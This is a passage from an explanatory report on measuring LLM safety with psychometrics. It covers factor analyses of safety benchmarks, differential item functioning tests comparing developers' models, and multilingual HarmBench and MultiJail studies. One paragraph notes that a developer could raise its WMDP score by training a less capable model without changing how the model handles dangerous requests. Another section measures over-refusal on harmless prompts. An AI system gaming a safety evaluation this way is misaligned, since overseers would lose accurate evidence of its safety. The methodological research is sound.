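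The evidence for the third factor is weakest. Only two benchmarks define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and they are the only two in the suite scored by searching for fixed phrases. The factor could therefore partly reflect how models word their refusals. This is a realistic concern, because *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) combined the prompts of five harm benchmarks with the scoring methods of all five, across 13 open models, and found that changing the scoring method introduced more variation than changing the prompts. An auditor could check the third factor by rescoring the saved AdvBench and Health-ORSC responses with a language-model judge and repeating the analysis.

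Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't settle whether there are two dimensions or three. One version of parallel analysis retained three and another retained two. The only conclusion they regard as robust is that there are at least two.

### When a safety benchmark measures reasoning

A safety benchmark can also track a capability. In September 2026 the nonprofit research institute Ai2 published *BenchMIRT*, a method for finding such cases. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional response model to the results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety, with more than 34,000 questions in all. Without information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

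| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with "safety" as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Safety | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The dimension probably runs from safe to unsafe, since HarmBench's −0.90 would otherwise mean that safer models do worse on it. The direction of a latent dimension is arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every model's level and every item's weight leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ai2 classifies HarmBench and WildJailbreak as aligned with their stated goal, which makes sense only if a large negative number indicates a strong link with safety. Anyone reusing the published scores should reverse this dimension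 first.

Scores on BBQ, the test of social bias, are strongly related to reasoning and almost unrelated to safety. Its questions require a model to keep track of who did what, so a low score may come from confusion instead of prejudice. An earlier factor analysis of 29 models, which Kearns reviews, also grouped BBQ with reasoning tasks.

WMDP tests models for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, and models score better when they don't provide it. Models that reason better tend to know more, so they score worse. A developer could improve its score by training a less capable model, without changing how the model treats dangerous requests.

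The averages also hide differences within benchmarks. HarmBench's copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less related to safety than the rest. In WildJailbreak, the 250 harmless prompts out of 2,250 were more closely associated with reasoning. This differs from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' result, in which over-refusal was the opposite end of strictness. One possible reason is that their suite had no reasoning benchmarks, so it could not show whether over-refusal was related to reasoning. Another is that weaker models may fail harmless prompts because they misunderstand them.

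Ai2's method correctly predicted 79% of held-out responses, while a simpler method using only each model's average on the benchmark predicted 70%. But the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on randomly held-out questions. All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to current ones. Ai2 also cautions that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. The set had six reasoning and ten safety benchmarks, so the method was likely to separate reasoning from safety and had little chance of finding honesty as a third dimension.

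### Allowing for model size

Larger models do better on most capability tests, so a factor that looks like a general ability may largely reflect size. Kearns ran an ordinary factor analysis on the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. A dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and model size alone predicted 47% of the variation in that factor.

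Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. Each capability depends on the logarithm of the number of parameters plus an error, and each task score depends on the capabilities plus another error. Kearns also allowed for guessing and then converted the scores to log-odds. The new model had two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance, instead of one dominant factor. A third factor accounted for 14% and involved much the same tasks as the second factor in the ordinary analysis.

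Kearns concludes that the general factor was an artifact of size. The results don't quite support this, because converting the scores to log-odds without including size gave three factors with almost the same shares as when size was included (41%, 37% and 14%). Including size did improve AIC and BIC. The new model also predicted held-out tasks with a lower average error than a method based on principal components (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64). The study was exploratory and included no safety benchmarks.

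Another check from the same study is easier to apply to a safety suite. Kearns predicted each task score from model size, then correlated the parts of the scores that size didn't predict. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained some of what the tasks had in common, but far from all of it.

Because many developers don't disclose the size of their models, Wang and colleagues measured capability by scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They found that a benchmark's relation to capability can depend on how the benchmark is scored. On R-Judge, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, while the share of safe records correctly identified correlated at only 0.16.

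Adjusting scores for model size or knowledge can also remove real differences in the trait. If developers put more safety training into their largest models, those models may really be more inclined to refuse harmful requests. The auditor should report results with and without the adjustment.

### The case for a single dimension

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety is mainly one-dimensional. They gave 61 model configurations 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. The largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 they required to fit a single trait. Models that refused one type of harm generally refused others, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a shared mechanism. They also cite research finding that a single direction in models' internal activity controls refusal. On a second dataset the eigenvalue ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.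 Spagliardi and colleagues take the opposite view, that safety benchmarks target varied kinds of harm rather than one underlying competence.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used a dataset of harmful prompts and didn't test for over-refusal or truthfulness. On such prompts, recognizing harm, refusing readily and reacting to keywords all raise the score, so they are hard to tell apart. A high eigenvalue ratio also doesn't rule out a second dimension, since the ratio was about 15 in the earlier example with 95 congruent and five opposed items.

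It can't be the whole explanation, though. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench also test harm refusal, yet Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that they loaded on separate factors from HarmBench. Stewart and colleagues rejected a single dimension even within HarmBench.

The pool of models probably matters too. The 61 configurations came from only 16 base models and five developers, and configurations of the same base model differed only in sampling settings. Grok models made up 16 of the 61 and produced unsafe responses 5.3% to 28.1% of the time, compared with 2.3% to 11.8% for the others. When one group does worse on most prompts, results on those prompts correlate, which enlarges the first eigenvalue. Zhang and colleagues refitted their response model with one configuration per base model and got nearly the same ranking, but a stable ranking doesn't show there is only one dimension.

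Small pools of models can also mislead in the other direction. With seven models, Wang and colleagues at first saw an apparent trade-off between recognizing safe records on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm. The correlation was −0.64, but it was 0.02 with 18 models. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of those 18 had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

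An auditor could test these explanations by recalculating the eigenvalues with one configuration per base model, then without Grok, and then with harmless prompts added. For now, the evidence supports the conclusion that a model that refuses one kind of openly harmful request will usually refuse others, but that its score on those requests poorly predicts its over-refusal, truthfulness or social bias. This conclusion is narrower than the claim that safety is one-dimensional.

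### What a factor's name can establish

Researchers name a factor by looking at the items or benchmarks that load on it, and the name can be wrong. In the analysis of 29 models that Kearns reviews, the largest factor was called "Comprehension", but it correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they "eyeballed carefully" the patterns behind their three factor names and that the names need more validation. "Contextual harm" seems especially uncertain because AdvBench helps define it.

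A factor may not correspond to any single cause. Stanford AIMS Lab describes network models, in which items influence each other directly. For example, training a model to refuse requests for malware might also make it refuse requests for phishing emails, which might affect how it handles other fraud. If enough of these links exist, the responses can look almost exactly as if one trait had produced them. An auditor can't distinguish the two explanations by fit alone, and also needs to know how the items were written and how well each explanation predicts new responses.

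The name does matter for DIF, because an auditor who relies on it may match models on the wrong score. To test refusal items, the auditor should match on items that appear to measure refusal and leave out benchmarks such as BBQ and WMDP, even if a leaderboard lists them under safety. If the trait and the heuristic are separate dimensions, matching on estimates of both can show whether the heuristic accounts for the difference between developers.

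## Testing an item for differences between equally matched models

A test for differential item functioning (DIF) compares how often models from two groups pass an item when the models have about the same trait level. The auditor chooses the groups and the score used to match models, tests each item, corrects for the number of tests, and then judges whether any difference is large enough to matter.

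Raw pass rates can't replace this comparison. In the teaching text *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs analyzes a 31-item mathematics test that 745 male and 755 female students took. On one item, the male students were 7 points ahead, but the difference was negligible among students with similar total scores. On another, the female students were only 3 points ahead, but the difference between matched students was moderate.

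### Fixing the groups beforehand

An auditor can group models by developer or size, and Truong and Koyejo also suggest training method or architecture. The auditor should choose which groups to compare before looking at the responses, because there are many possible comparisons. Ten developers form 45 pairs, so testing 100 items for each pair takes 4,500 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, about 225 of those tests would flag an item even if no item had differential item functioning (DIF).

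Stewart and colleagues chose in advance to compare OpenAI with Anthropic and closed models with open-weight ones. They compared only developers with at least eight models, a minimum they call pragmatic, not validated. Model size is continuous, so an auditor should either set the cutoff between large and small models in advance or include the logarithm of size in the regression described below.

In comparisons of languages or prompt framings, by contrast, the same models can appear in both groups. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models translated versions of two benchmarks and compared each language with English. An auditor could compare blunt requests with the same requests framed as fiction. The DIF test would show which items the framing affects more than the rest. It would not show the framing's overall effect,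 because that also changes the matching score, so the auditor should report that effect separately.

Whatever the grouping, the groups must differ in the suspected heuristic, since one that all models share equally produces no DIF.

### Choosing the matching score

The simplest matching score is the number of items passed. An estimate of θ from a response model is usually better because it accounts for differences in discrimination. The auditor also has to decide which items contribute to the score.

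Suppose one developer's models reliably refuse most harmful requests but are less reliable on cybercrime. Many cybercrime items will show DIF if the auditor matches models on overall refusal, but few or none will if the auditor matches them on refusal of cybercrime requests, because that score already includes the weakness. Stewart and colleagues caution that a narrow score can hide a real difference between developers in this way, partly because it comes from the same items being tested. Reporting both analyses lets readers see whether a difference concerns a whole domain or a single item.

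### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts models into bands by their matching score and compares the groups only within each band. In one band, let A and B be the numbers of reference models that pass and fail the item, C and D the numbers of focal models that pass and fail, and N the total number of models. The common odds ratio is

odds ratio = Σ(A·D/N) / Σ(B·C/N)

where Σ means adding up over the bands. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means that reference models do better than focal models with similar scores.

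Suppose an auditor has 60 models in three trait bands, with ten from each group in every band:

| Trait band | Reference pass / fail | Focal pass / fail | A·D/N | B·C/N | Expected reference passes (E) | Variance (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 / 6 | 2 / 8 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 1.11 |
| Middle | 7 / 3 | 4 / 6 | 2.10 | 0.60 | 5.5 | 1.30 |
| High | 9 / 1 | 7 / 3 | 1.35 | 0.35 | 8.0 | 0.84 |
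| Total | 20 / 10 | 13 / 17 | 5.05 | 1.55 | 16.5 | 3.25 |

The odds ratio is 5.05/1.55, or about 3.26. If focal models at some trait level pass half the time, reference models at the same level would pass about 77% of the time.

Odds ratios are lopsided, since 3.26 and 0.31 represent equally large differences in opposite directions. The Educational Testing Service therefore multiplies the natural logarithm of the ratio by −2.35 to put it on the "delta" scale the company uses for item difficulty. Here delta is −2.35 × ln(3.26), or about −2.8. A negative value means the item favors the reference group.

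The direction of a difference is easy to get backwards. In a simulation by Truong and Koyejo, a code comment describes five items as easier for the second group, but the formula below it makes them harder. Comparing the sign of the difference with the pass rates in the table catches this mistake.

To test whether the difference could be chance, the auditor compares the reference group's passes with the number expected if group made no difference:

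χ² = (|ΣA − ΣE| − 0.5)² / ΣV

If a band has R reference models, F focal models and M passes in all, then E = R·M/N and V = R·F·M·(N − M) / (N²(N − 1)). The 0.5 is a continuity correction, which accounts for passes coming in whole numbers. In the example, χ² is (3.5 − 0.5)²/3.25, or about 2.8, and p is about 0.10. A difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten if the item had no DIF. Without the correction, p would be about 0.05.

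### Logistic regression

Logistic regression can use the trait estimate directly, without dividing it into bands:

log-odds of passing = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃(θ × G)

The group variable G is 1 for reference models and 0 for focal models. The auditor fits the formula with the trait alone, then adds the group, and then adds trait times group. After each addition, the test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

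If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ doesn't, the item shows uniform DIF, meaning one group has the same log-odds advantage at every trait level. If β₃ differs from zero, the DIF is non-uniform, so the advantage changes with the trait level and may switch from one group to the other.

With the three bands coded as θ = −1, 0 and 1, β₂ in the 60-model example is 1.18, which again gives an odds ratio of 3.26, but p is now about 0.04. Significance depends on the test for the same responses because all these p-values rely on approximations that are rough with 60 models.

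The Mantel-Haenszel test can completely miss non-uniform DIF. Consider a second item in the same pool:

| Trait band | Reference passes (of 10) | Focal passes (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 5 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 |
| High | 8 | 5 |

The groups differ by 30 points in both outer bands, but the common odds ratio is exactly 1. In the logistic regression, β₃ is significant (p about 0.04). A refusal item might produce this pattern if the focal models responded to it at random while the reference models' refusals depended on the trait.

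On item 26 of the mathematics test in Briggs's data, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio was 1.10 and not significant (p = 0.51), but a regression-based method found strong non-uniform DIF (p = 0.0001). That test had 1,500 students. An interaction is harder to estimate than a simple group difference, so auditors with a few dozen models will usually miss all but extreme cases.

When groups are small, every reference model may pass an item that some focal models fail, and the best-fitting β₂ can then be infinite. Stewart and colleagues therefore used a ridge penalty, which pulls large coefficients toward zero. They used the regression to check their Mantel-Haenszel results, not to replace them.

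Regression can also help explain why an item was flagged. Borsboom and colleagues propose matching people on their position within their own group, measured in standard deviations from the group's average. If an item shows DIF under ordinary matching but not under this method, people are probably comparing themselves with others in their own group, as in the paper's basketball example. However, this method removes any average trait difference between the groups, so it cannot replace the ordinary test.

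### Multiple-group item response models

A multiple-group test fits the response formula to both groups at once and lets one item have different properties in each:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_g(θ − b_g)))

The subscript g stands for the group. The DIF is uniform if only the difficulties differ and non-uniform if the discriminations differ, in which case the curves cross.

Item difficulties estimated separately for each group can't be compared directly. As Briggs explains, software usually sets each group's average θ to 0, so a real difference in average θ between the groups appears as a difference in every item's difficulty.

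Anchor items put the two groups on the same scale. The auditor constrains each anchor item to have the same a and b in both groups, sets the reference group's mean θ to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, and estimates the focal group's mean and standard deviation from the data. The auditor then fits the data twice, once with the tested item's a and b equal across the groups and once with both free to differ. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two fits. Freeing a and b gives the test two degrees of freedom, so the statistic must exceed 5.99 to be significant at the 5% level.

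This method has the advantage of expressing DIF in units of the trait. For an item with a discrimination of 1.5 in both groups, an odds ratio of 3.26 means that the item is about 0.8 units harder for the focal group.

The method needs more models than most auditors have. Stewart and colleagues decided against it because they had only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and no one has shown that its estimates are reliable for groups that small. They add that the simpler tests have the same problem.

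Dhar and colleagues used a reduced version with about 100 models. They fitted the one-parameter formula to each language, used anchors to put the difficulties on a common scale, and tested whether each remaining item was still harder or easier than in English. If the anchors are 0.6 units harder in Swahili on average and another item is 1.5 units harder, that item's corrected shift is 0.9. They tested only difficulty, because no set of items had discriminations stable enough to serve as anchors, and testing guessing parameters would have required many more responses.

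Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages as anchors. This is sensible if most items are sound, but a stable rank shows only that an item's difficulty changed along with that of most other items. In a refusal test made up mostly of congruent items, using this method to compare developers would probably select congruent items as anchors. Auditors would do better to choose anchors by content before the analysis, preferably items on which the heuristic favors neither answer, and then check whether another defensible set changes the result.

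### Purification

Biased items can distort the matching score and make sound items look faulty. The standard remedy is purification, also called refinement. The auditor tests all items, removes the flagged ones from the matching score, recalculates it, and tests every item again, including those removed from the score. The auditor repeats this until two rounds in a row flag the same items. Briggs uses a method called lordif, which keeps flagged items but estimates their properties separately for each group, with the unflagged items as anchors.

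In Briggs's example, lordif had flagged five of the 31 items after four rounds, and the male students' average advantage had fallen from 0.137 to 0.087 standard deviations. About 37% of the apparent gap came from the flagged items. No student's estimate moved by more than 0.14, well below the typical standard error of 0.38, but the two groups' estimates tended to shift in opposite directions. Similarly, DIF can have a trivial effect on any single model's score and still distort a comparison between developers.

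Zwick (2012) finds in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that purification improves detection when most DIF favors the same group but can reduce detection when DIF is balanced between the groups. Zwick recommends purification when the likely pattern is unknown.

An auditor looking for a heuristic usually knows something about the pattern, and in that case purification can do harm. In the earlier keyword example with 80% congruent items, matching on the total score left a much larger gap on the opposed items, so they are the most likely to be flagged. Once purification removes them, the matching score includes the full effect of the habit, and the congruent items appear sound while the opposed ones appear defective. Testing more models would make this outcome more certain.

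The auditor should therefore check whether each flagged item was labeled congruent or opposed beforehand. If nearly all have the same label, purification may have kept the heuristic in the matching score and removed the evidence of it. Repeating the test with equal numbers of congruent and opposed items in the matching score, or with only neutral items, would show how much the result depends on which items are used for matching.

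### Correcting for many tests

Testing 100 sound items at the 5% level produces about five false flags. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study of DIF in educational tests, therefore warns that when only about 5% of items are flagged, many of those flags may be errors. A stricter threshold removes some false flags but also some correct ones.

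A family-wise correction limits the chance of even one false flag. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of items, so with 100 items a p-value must be below 0.0005 for an item to be flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Dhar and colleagues used, instead limits the expected share of flags that are false. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.0005, the next with 0.0010, and so on. It then finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that item and all those ranked before it.

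Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0012, 0.0019 and 0.0040, and all the others are above 0.05. Bonferroni flags one item and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four. Benjamini–Hochberg is looser and suits an auditor looking for items to reread, but a public claim that a particular item works differently for a named developer's models calls for Bonferroni.

Both corrections substantially reduce statistical power in small pools. With 100 items and estimates as imprecise as those in the 60-model example, an item would need an odds ratio of about 8 to pass the Bonferroni threshold. An auditor who has a hypothesis about a heuristic can avoid most of this loss by testing all the opposed items as a group.

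### Setting cut-offs by simulation

Textbook p-values are unreliable in small pools, but an auditor can use simulation to find out how large the statistics get by chance. Stewart and colleagues did this for each comparison:

1. Fit a response model to the real matrix, ignoring the groups.
2. Use each model's estimated trait and each item's properties to calculate the chance of a pass in every cell.
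3. Draw a random pass or fail for every cell with those chances. The new matrix has no DIF, because the group labels played no part in generating it.
4. Run the full DIF test on the simulated matrix with the original group labels, and record the largest statistic among all the items.
5. Repeat this 5,000 times and use the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima as the cut-off.

If the fitted response model is correct, only about 5% of matrices without DIF will have any item above this cut-off. The auditor can instead calculate a separate cut-off for each item from its simulated statistics, but about 5% of items without DIF will then exceed their cut-offs. In one of Stewart and colleagues' comparisons, 94 of 398 items exceeded their separate cut-offs, and only 13 exceeded the family-wise cut-off.

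A cut-off set by simulation automatically reflects the actual group sizes, band widths and item difficulties. The simulation must keep the real difference in average trait level between the groups, as lordif's does, and re-estimate the matching score in every simulated matrix to reproduce errors caused by imperfect matching.

The simulation also relies on the assumptions of the fitted response model. If the real responses depend on two dimensions but the simulated responses depend on only one, the cut-off may be too low to account for chance variation in the real data. Drawing each cell independently assumes that related models have nothing in common beyond their trait levels.

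### Judging the size of the difference

With thousands of test-takers, a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The Educational Testing Service therefore sorts items into classes that depend on both size and significance:

| Class | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | Negligible | Delta is smaller than 1 in size, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B | Moderate | Everything else |
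| C | Large | Delta is at least 1.5 in size and significantly larger than 1 |

A delta of −1 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5. If the focal pass rate is 50%, the reference pass rate would be 60% at a delta of −1 and 65% at a delta of −1.5.

The item in the 60-model example has a delta of −2.8, almost twice the minimum size for class C. But its corrected p-value is 0.10, so the rule puts it in class A, "negligible".

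If the auditor had 120 models with the same pass rates, the estimated difference would be identical, but p would fall to about 0.01 and the item would move straight to class C. In a small pool, class A therefore contains both items with little DIF and items with too little data to judge. The rule was designed for large examinations, and even there, according to Zwick, the class C criterion often fails to detect DIF.

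Flagging items by odds ratio alone, without testing for significance, would be worse. Truong and Koyejo's teaching example, which simulates 200 models, does this by flagging any item with an odds ratio above 1.5 or below 1/1.5. In a 60-model pool like the one above, this rule would flag nearly half of the items that had no DIF.

A confidence interval is more informative than a class. In the example, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.0 to 10.7, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to a very large one. The auditor should report the item as undetermined and collect more models or write similar items to test with it. The auditor should label an item "negligible" only if its whole interval lies within the range they consider unimportant, such as 0.65 to 1.53, the odds ratios for deltas between 1 and −1. With 60 models, very few items will meet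 this standard.

### Poor matching and little overlap

Models in the same band can differ in trait level. Suppose the reference models' average θ is 0.5, the focal models' is −0.5, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. If the auditor divides all the models into three equal bands, the reference models in the top band will average about 0.3 units higher than the focal models there. On an item with a discrimination of 2 and no DIF, this difference produces a log-odds gap of about 0.5 in that band, or more than 1 on the delta scale.

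Measurement error has a similar effect. If the matching score has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of its variance within each group reflects real differences in the trait, groups whose average trait levels differ by one unit will still differ by about 0.2 units after matching.

Evidence on how often this causes false flags is mixed. Kim's *Controlling Type I Error Rate in Evaluating Differential Item Functioning* cites earlier research linking the false-flag rate to test length, sample size, differences between group averages, and other factors. But in simulations reported in *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, the Mantel-Haenszel test produced no more false flags than expected, whatever the test length, sample size, ability level or item properties. Matching on a long test with many score levels should leave much less mismatch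 than matching on three wide bands.

Using more bands improves the matching but leaves fewer models in each band. A band that contains only one group adds nothing to either sum in the odds ratio. Suppose the reference group has 2, 8 and 20 models in the low, middle and high bands, and the focal group has 20, 8 and 2. These 60 models provide about as much information as 30 models split evenly between the two groups in each band.

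Logistic regression doesn't solve a lack of overlap between the two groups' matching scores. It will produce a group coefficient even if every reference model scores above every focal model, but that coefficient depends entirely on assuming that the fitted curve holds where one group has no models. The auditor should plot both groups' scores before testing and limit any conclusion to the range where they overlap. Closed and open-weight models are an obvious case to check, since in Stewart and colleagues' pool the closed models passed 78% of items on average and the open-weight ones 51%.

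### Effects that cancel across items

Testing items in bundles can hide DIF if the items' effects go in opposite directions. In the keyword example, focal models with a true θ of 0 beat matched reference models on congruent items by as much as they trail them on opposed items, so a bundle with equal numbers of both would show no difference. The auditor should bundle congruent and opposed items separately, or reverse the sign of the differences on one kind before adding up the differences.

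Equal total scores don't rule out DIF either, for the same reason. On an evenly split test, these two groups would have the same average score even though every item showed a large difference.

### Related models treated as independent

All these tests count each model as separate evidence. Suppose an auditor adds a variant of every model in the 60-model example, and each variant gives the same answers as its original. The pool now has 120 rows, p falls from 0.10 to 0.01, and the item moves from class A to class C, although the auditor has learned nothing.

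Real pools contain near-duplicates of this kind. The 11 Anthropic entries in Stewart and colleagues' pool include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that related models may have inflated the differences they found between developers. Their simulated cut-offs wouldn't correct for this, because the simulation draws every model's responses independently.

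How serious the problem is depends on the claim. If the auditor only wants to compare two developers' existing models, a quirk that one developer's models share is part of the difference under study. The auditor should still merge near-duplicates or keep one from each set. If the claim is about open-weight models in general, a quirk of one large developer's models could be mistaken for a property of the whole group.

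For a broader claim like this, the auditor can shuffle the group labels by developer instead of by model and count how often this produces a difference at least as large as the real one. With three developers in each group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, and each has a mirror image with a difference of the same size. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, no matter how many models each developer has released.

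## What item comparisons of language models have found

In October 2026, Stewart and colleagues published an audit of whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explains HarmBench scores. They tested how many dimensions the responses have, then used differential item functioning (DIF) to compare developers item by item. Other researchers have used DIF to compare languages, and to compare chatbots with people. These researchers found many items that function differently in different groups, but they could rarely show why.

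### The HarmBench audit

Stewart and colleagues chose HarmBench because the 81 models from the HELM Safety leaderboard still differ on it, with an average pass rate of 67%. They set aside AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest, which were nearly saturated.

HarmBench's 398 usable items include 199 direct harmful requests, 99 contextual ones, which embed the request in a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues compared a single refusal dimension with three correlated dimensions, one for each type of request. The table shows the log-loss on held-out responses, where lower is better:

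| Formula | One dimension | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | 0.330 | 0.263 |
| Two-parameter | 0.470 | 0.258 |
| Three-parameter | 0.322 | 0.261 |

Three dimensions predicted responses better than one under every formula. The typical probability given to the actual response rose from 72% in the best one-dimensional fit to 77% in the best three-dimensional fit, and three dimensions did better in all five random divisions of the data. Seven dimensions based on harm topics, such as cybercrime and harassment, did only slightly better than three, with a log-loss of 0.255. When Stewart and colleagues used software to derive the dimensions from the data, the log-loss stayed around 0.28 with anywhere from two to ten dimensions. The data therefore show that one dimension is too few, but they don't establish how many there are.

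The 0.470 probably reflects a fitting problem. The one-parameter formula is a special case of the two-parameter formula, which should therefore fit the training responses at least as well. But the published AIC values imply that it fitted them much worse. Dhar and colleagues stopped using the same software's fitting method for the two- and three-parameter formulas because its prior overwhelmed the data. The other two rows are a fairer comparison, and they also favor three dimensions.

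The copyright items differed most from the others. The dimensions for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79 with each other but at only 0.45 and 0.60, respectively, with the copyright dimension. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorized it. A model that never learned a song's lyrics can pass without any inclination to refuse. Ai2 likewise found that HarmBench's copyright questions were less related to safety than its other questions.

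To check whether the copyright items explained the whole advantage of two dimensions, Stewart and colleagues removed them and compared one dimension with two. Two dimensions again predicted better in all five divisions of the data, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293, but the typical probability assigned to the observed outcomes rose by only about one percentage point. The one-dimensional fit also used the two-parameter formula that had performed badly on the full data, so poor fitting might account for part of the gain. The case for separating direct from contextual requests is therefore much weaker than the case for separating copyright. Stewart and colleagues also caution that better prediction doesn't establish two distinct traits.

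Because all of HarmBench's prompts are meant to draw a refusal, the audit couldn't have detected a habit of refusing everything.

### Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic

Stewart and colleagues then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. The number of flagged items depended heavily on the matching score:

| Matching score | Mantel-Haenszel flags | Logistic regression flags |
|---|---|---|
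| Single HarmBench score | 13 | 17 |
| Separate score for each request type | 1 | 2 |
| Separate score for each harm topic | 2 | 5 |

One explanation is that the single score blends several traits, which can produce flags on items that work well. For example, if OpenAI's models were stronger on direct requests and Anthropic's on contextual ones, matching the models within each type of request would remove the flags.

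The other explanation is that the narrower scores absorbed real differences between developers, as in the earlier cybercrime example. Users would still encounter a weakness hidden in this way. Stewart and colleagues say their analysis can't rule out this explanation.

Under either explanation, the developers' models have different strengths across request types. An auditor can show these differences by reporting each developer's average on each type alongside the flags.

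Weaker signs of a difference remain within the request types. With a separate cut-off for each item, the Mantel-Haenszel test still flagged 50 items under the three narrower scores, compared with 94 under the single score. Chance alone should produce about 20, although related models could account for some of the excess. Cybercrime is the clearest remaining case. Even after matching on cybercrime items, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged two items and logistic regression flagged four.

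These comparisons rest on so few failures that the tests could easily miss a real difference on a single item. OpenAI's models passed 86.6% of items and Anthropic's 88.9%, so about three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model failed an average item. The comparison of closed with open-weight models flagged no items at the stricter cut-off under any matching score, despite a 27-point gap in average pass rates.

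Stewart and colleagues limit their conclusions to this pool of models and to HELM's scoring, since they didn't repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original classifier. One of HELM's two judges was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is a drawback because OpenAI is one of the groups. The newest models in the pool date from November 2025.

### Each prompt's extra weakness in a language

Zhang and colleagues, in a study from May 2026, built DIF into the response formula itself. They ran their 315 harmful prompts, from a dataset called MultiJail, ten times in each of the ten languages and collected 1.9 million responses from the 61 model configurations. Their formula for the chance of a safe response is

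P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]))

Here θ is the model's safety in English, and δ (delta) is how much its safety differs in another language. The prompt has difficulty b in English. γ (gamma) is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in that language. δ, γ and τ are zero for English.

Suppose a = 1, θ + δ = 1, b = −1 and γ = 0.2. With τ = 0, the model responds safely 86% of the time. With τ = 1.5, the rate drops to 57%, although neither the model's safety level nor the language's general difficulty has changed. This is DIF with languages as the groups, because models with equal trait levels have different chances of passing the same item.

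The responses alone can't separate γ from a uniform shift in τ, so Zhang and colleagues chose 40 anchor prompts that seemed to behave most similarly across languages and kept their τ values close to zero. For the other prompts, they used a prior that pulls most values toward zero but allows a few large ones.

In their simulations, this way of choosing anchors failed when all the shifts went in the same direction. Half of the prompts had DIF, but 60% of the chosen anchors did, which is worse than the 50% expected from picking at random. When the shifts went equally in both directions, only 4% of the chosen anchors had DIF. On a mostly congruent test, the shifts from a keyword habit also go mostly in one direction, which is another reason to choose anchors by content.

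#### Mistranslation and culture

The most extreme values of τ came from a prompt asking how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm. They were above 5 in seven languages and reached 8.20 in Bengali, where the translation asks about warming up a car. A model that explains how to warm up a car is answering a harmless question, so a low safety score on this item is weak evidence about its safety. The Chinese translation of another prompt changed drugging someone's drink to secretly drinking it.

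Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and judged 40 of them poor or unintelligible. Six of these 40 had τ values among the 50 most extreme, compared with about two expected by chance. But across all prompts, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Mistranslation seems to cause some of the worst outliers but little of the overall variation.

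The native speakers also examined 30 prompts that had extreme τ values despite perfect translations. They found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12 of them, such as a reference to the FBI or an American racial slur. Zhang and colleagues consider such gaps a plausible but unconfirmed factor, because the sample is small.

They also report that high values cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. The hot-wiring prompt strongly influences this result. Theft averages 4.02 among the 100 highest values, well above most other categories, but without that prompt's seven largest values it would average about 2.1, which is unremarkable.

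Language and harm category together explain only 8% of the variation in τ. Estimates from two halves of the data correlated at 0.90, so the differences are too consistent to be mostly noise, but most of the variation has no known cause.

#### Models that were less safe in English

Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 Grok configurations, although they had expected models to be less safe in languages with little training data. Grok gave unsafe responses 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. They checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the requests. Signs of incomprehension appeared in just 2.2% of its responses, and correcting for them changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point.

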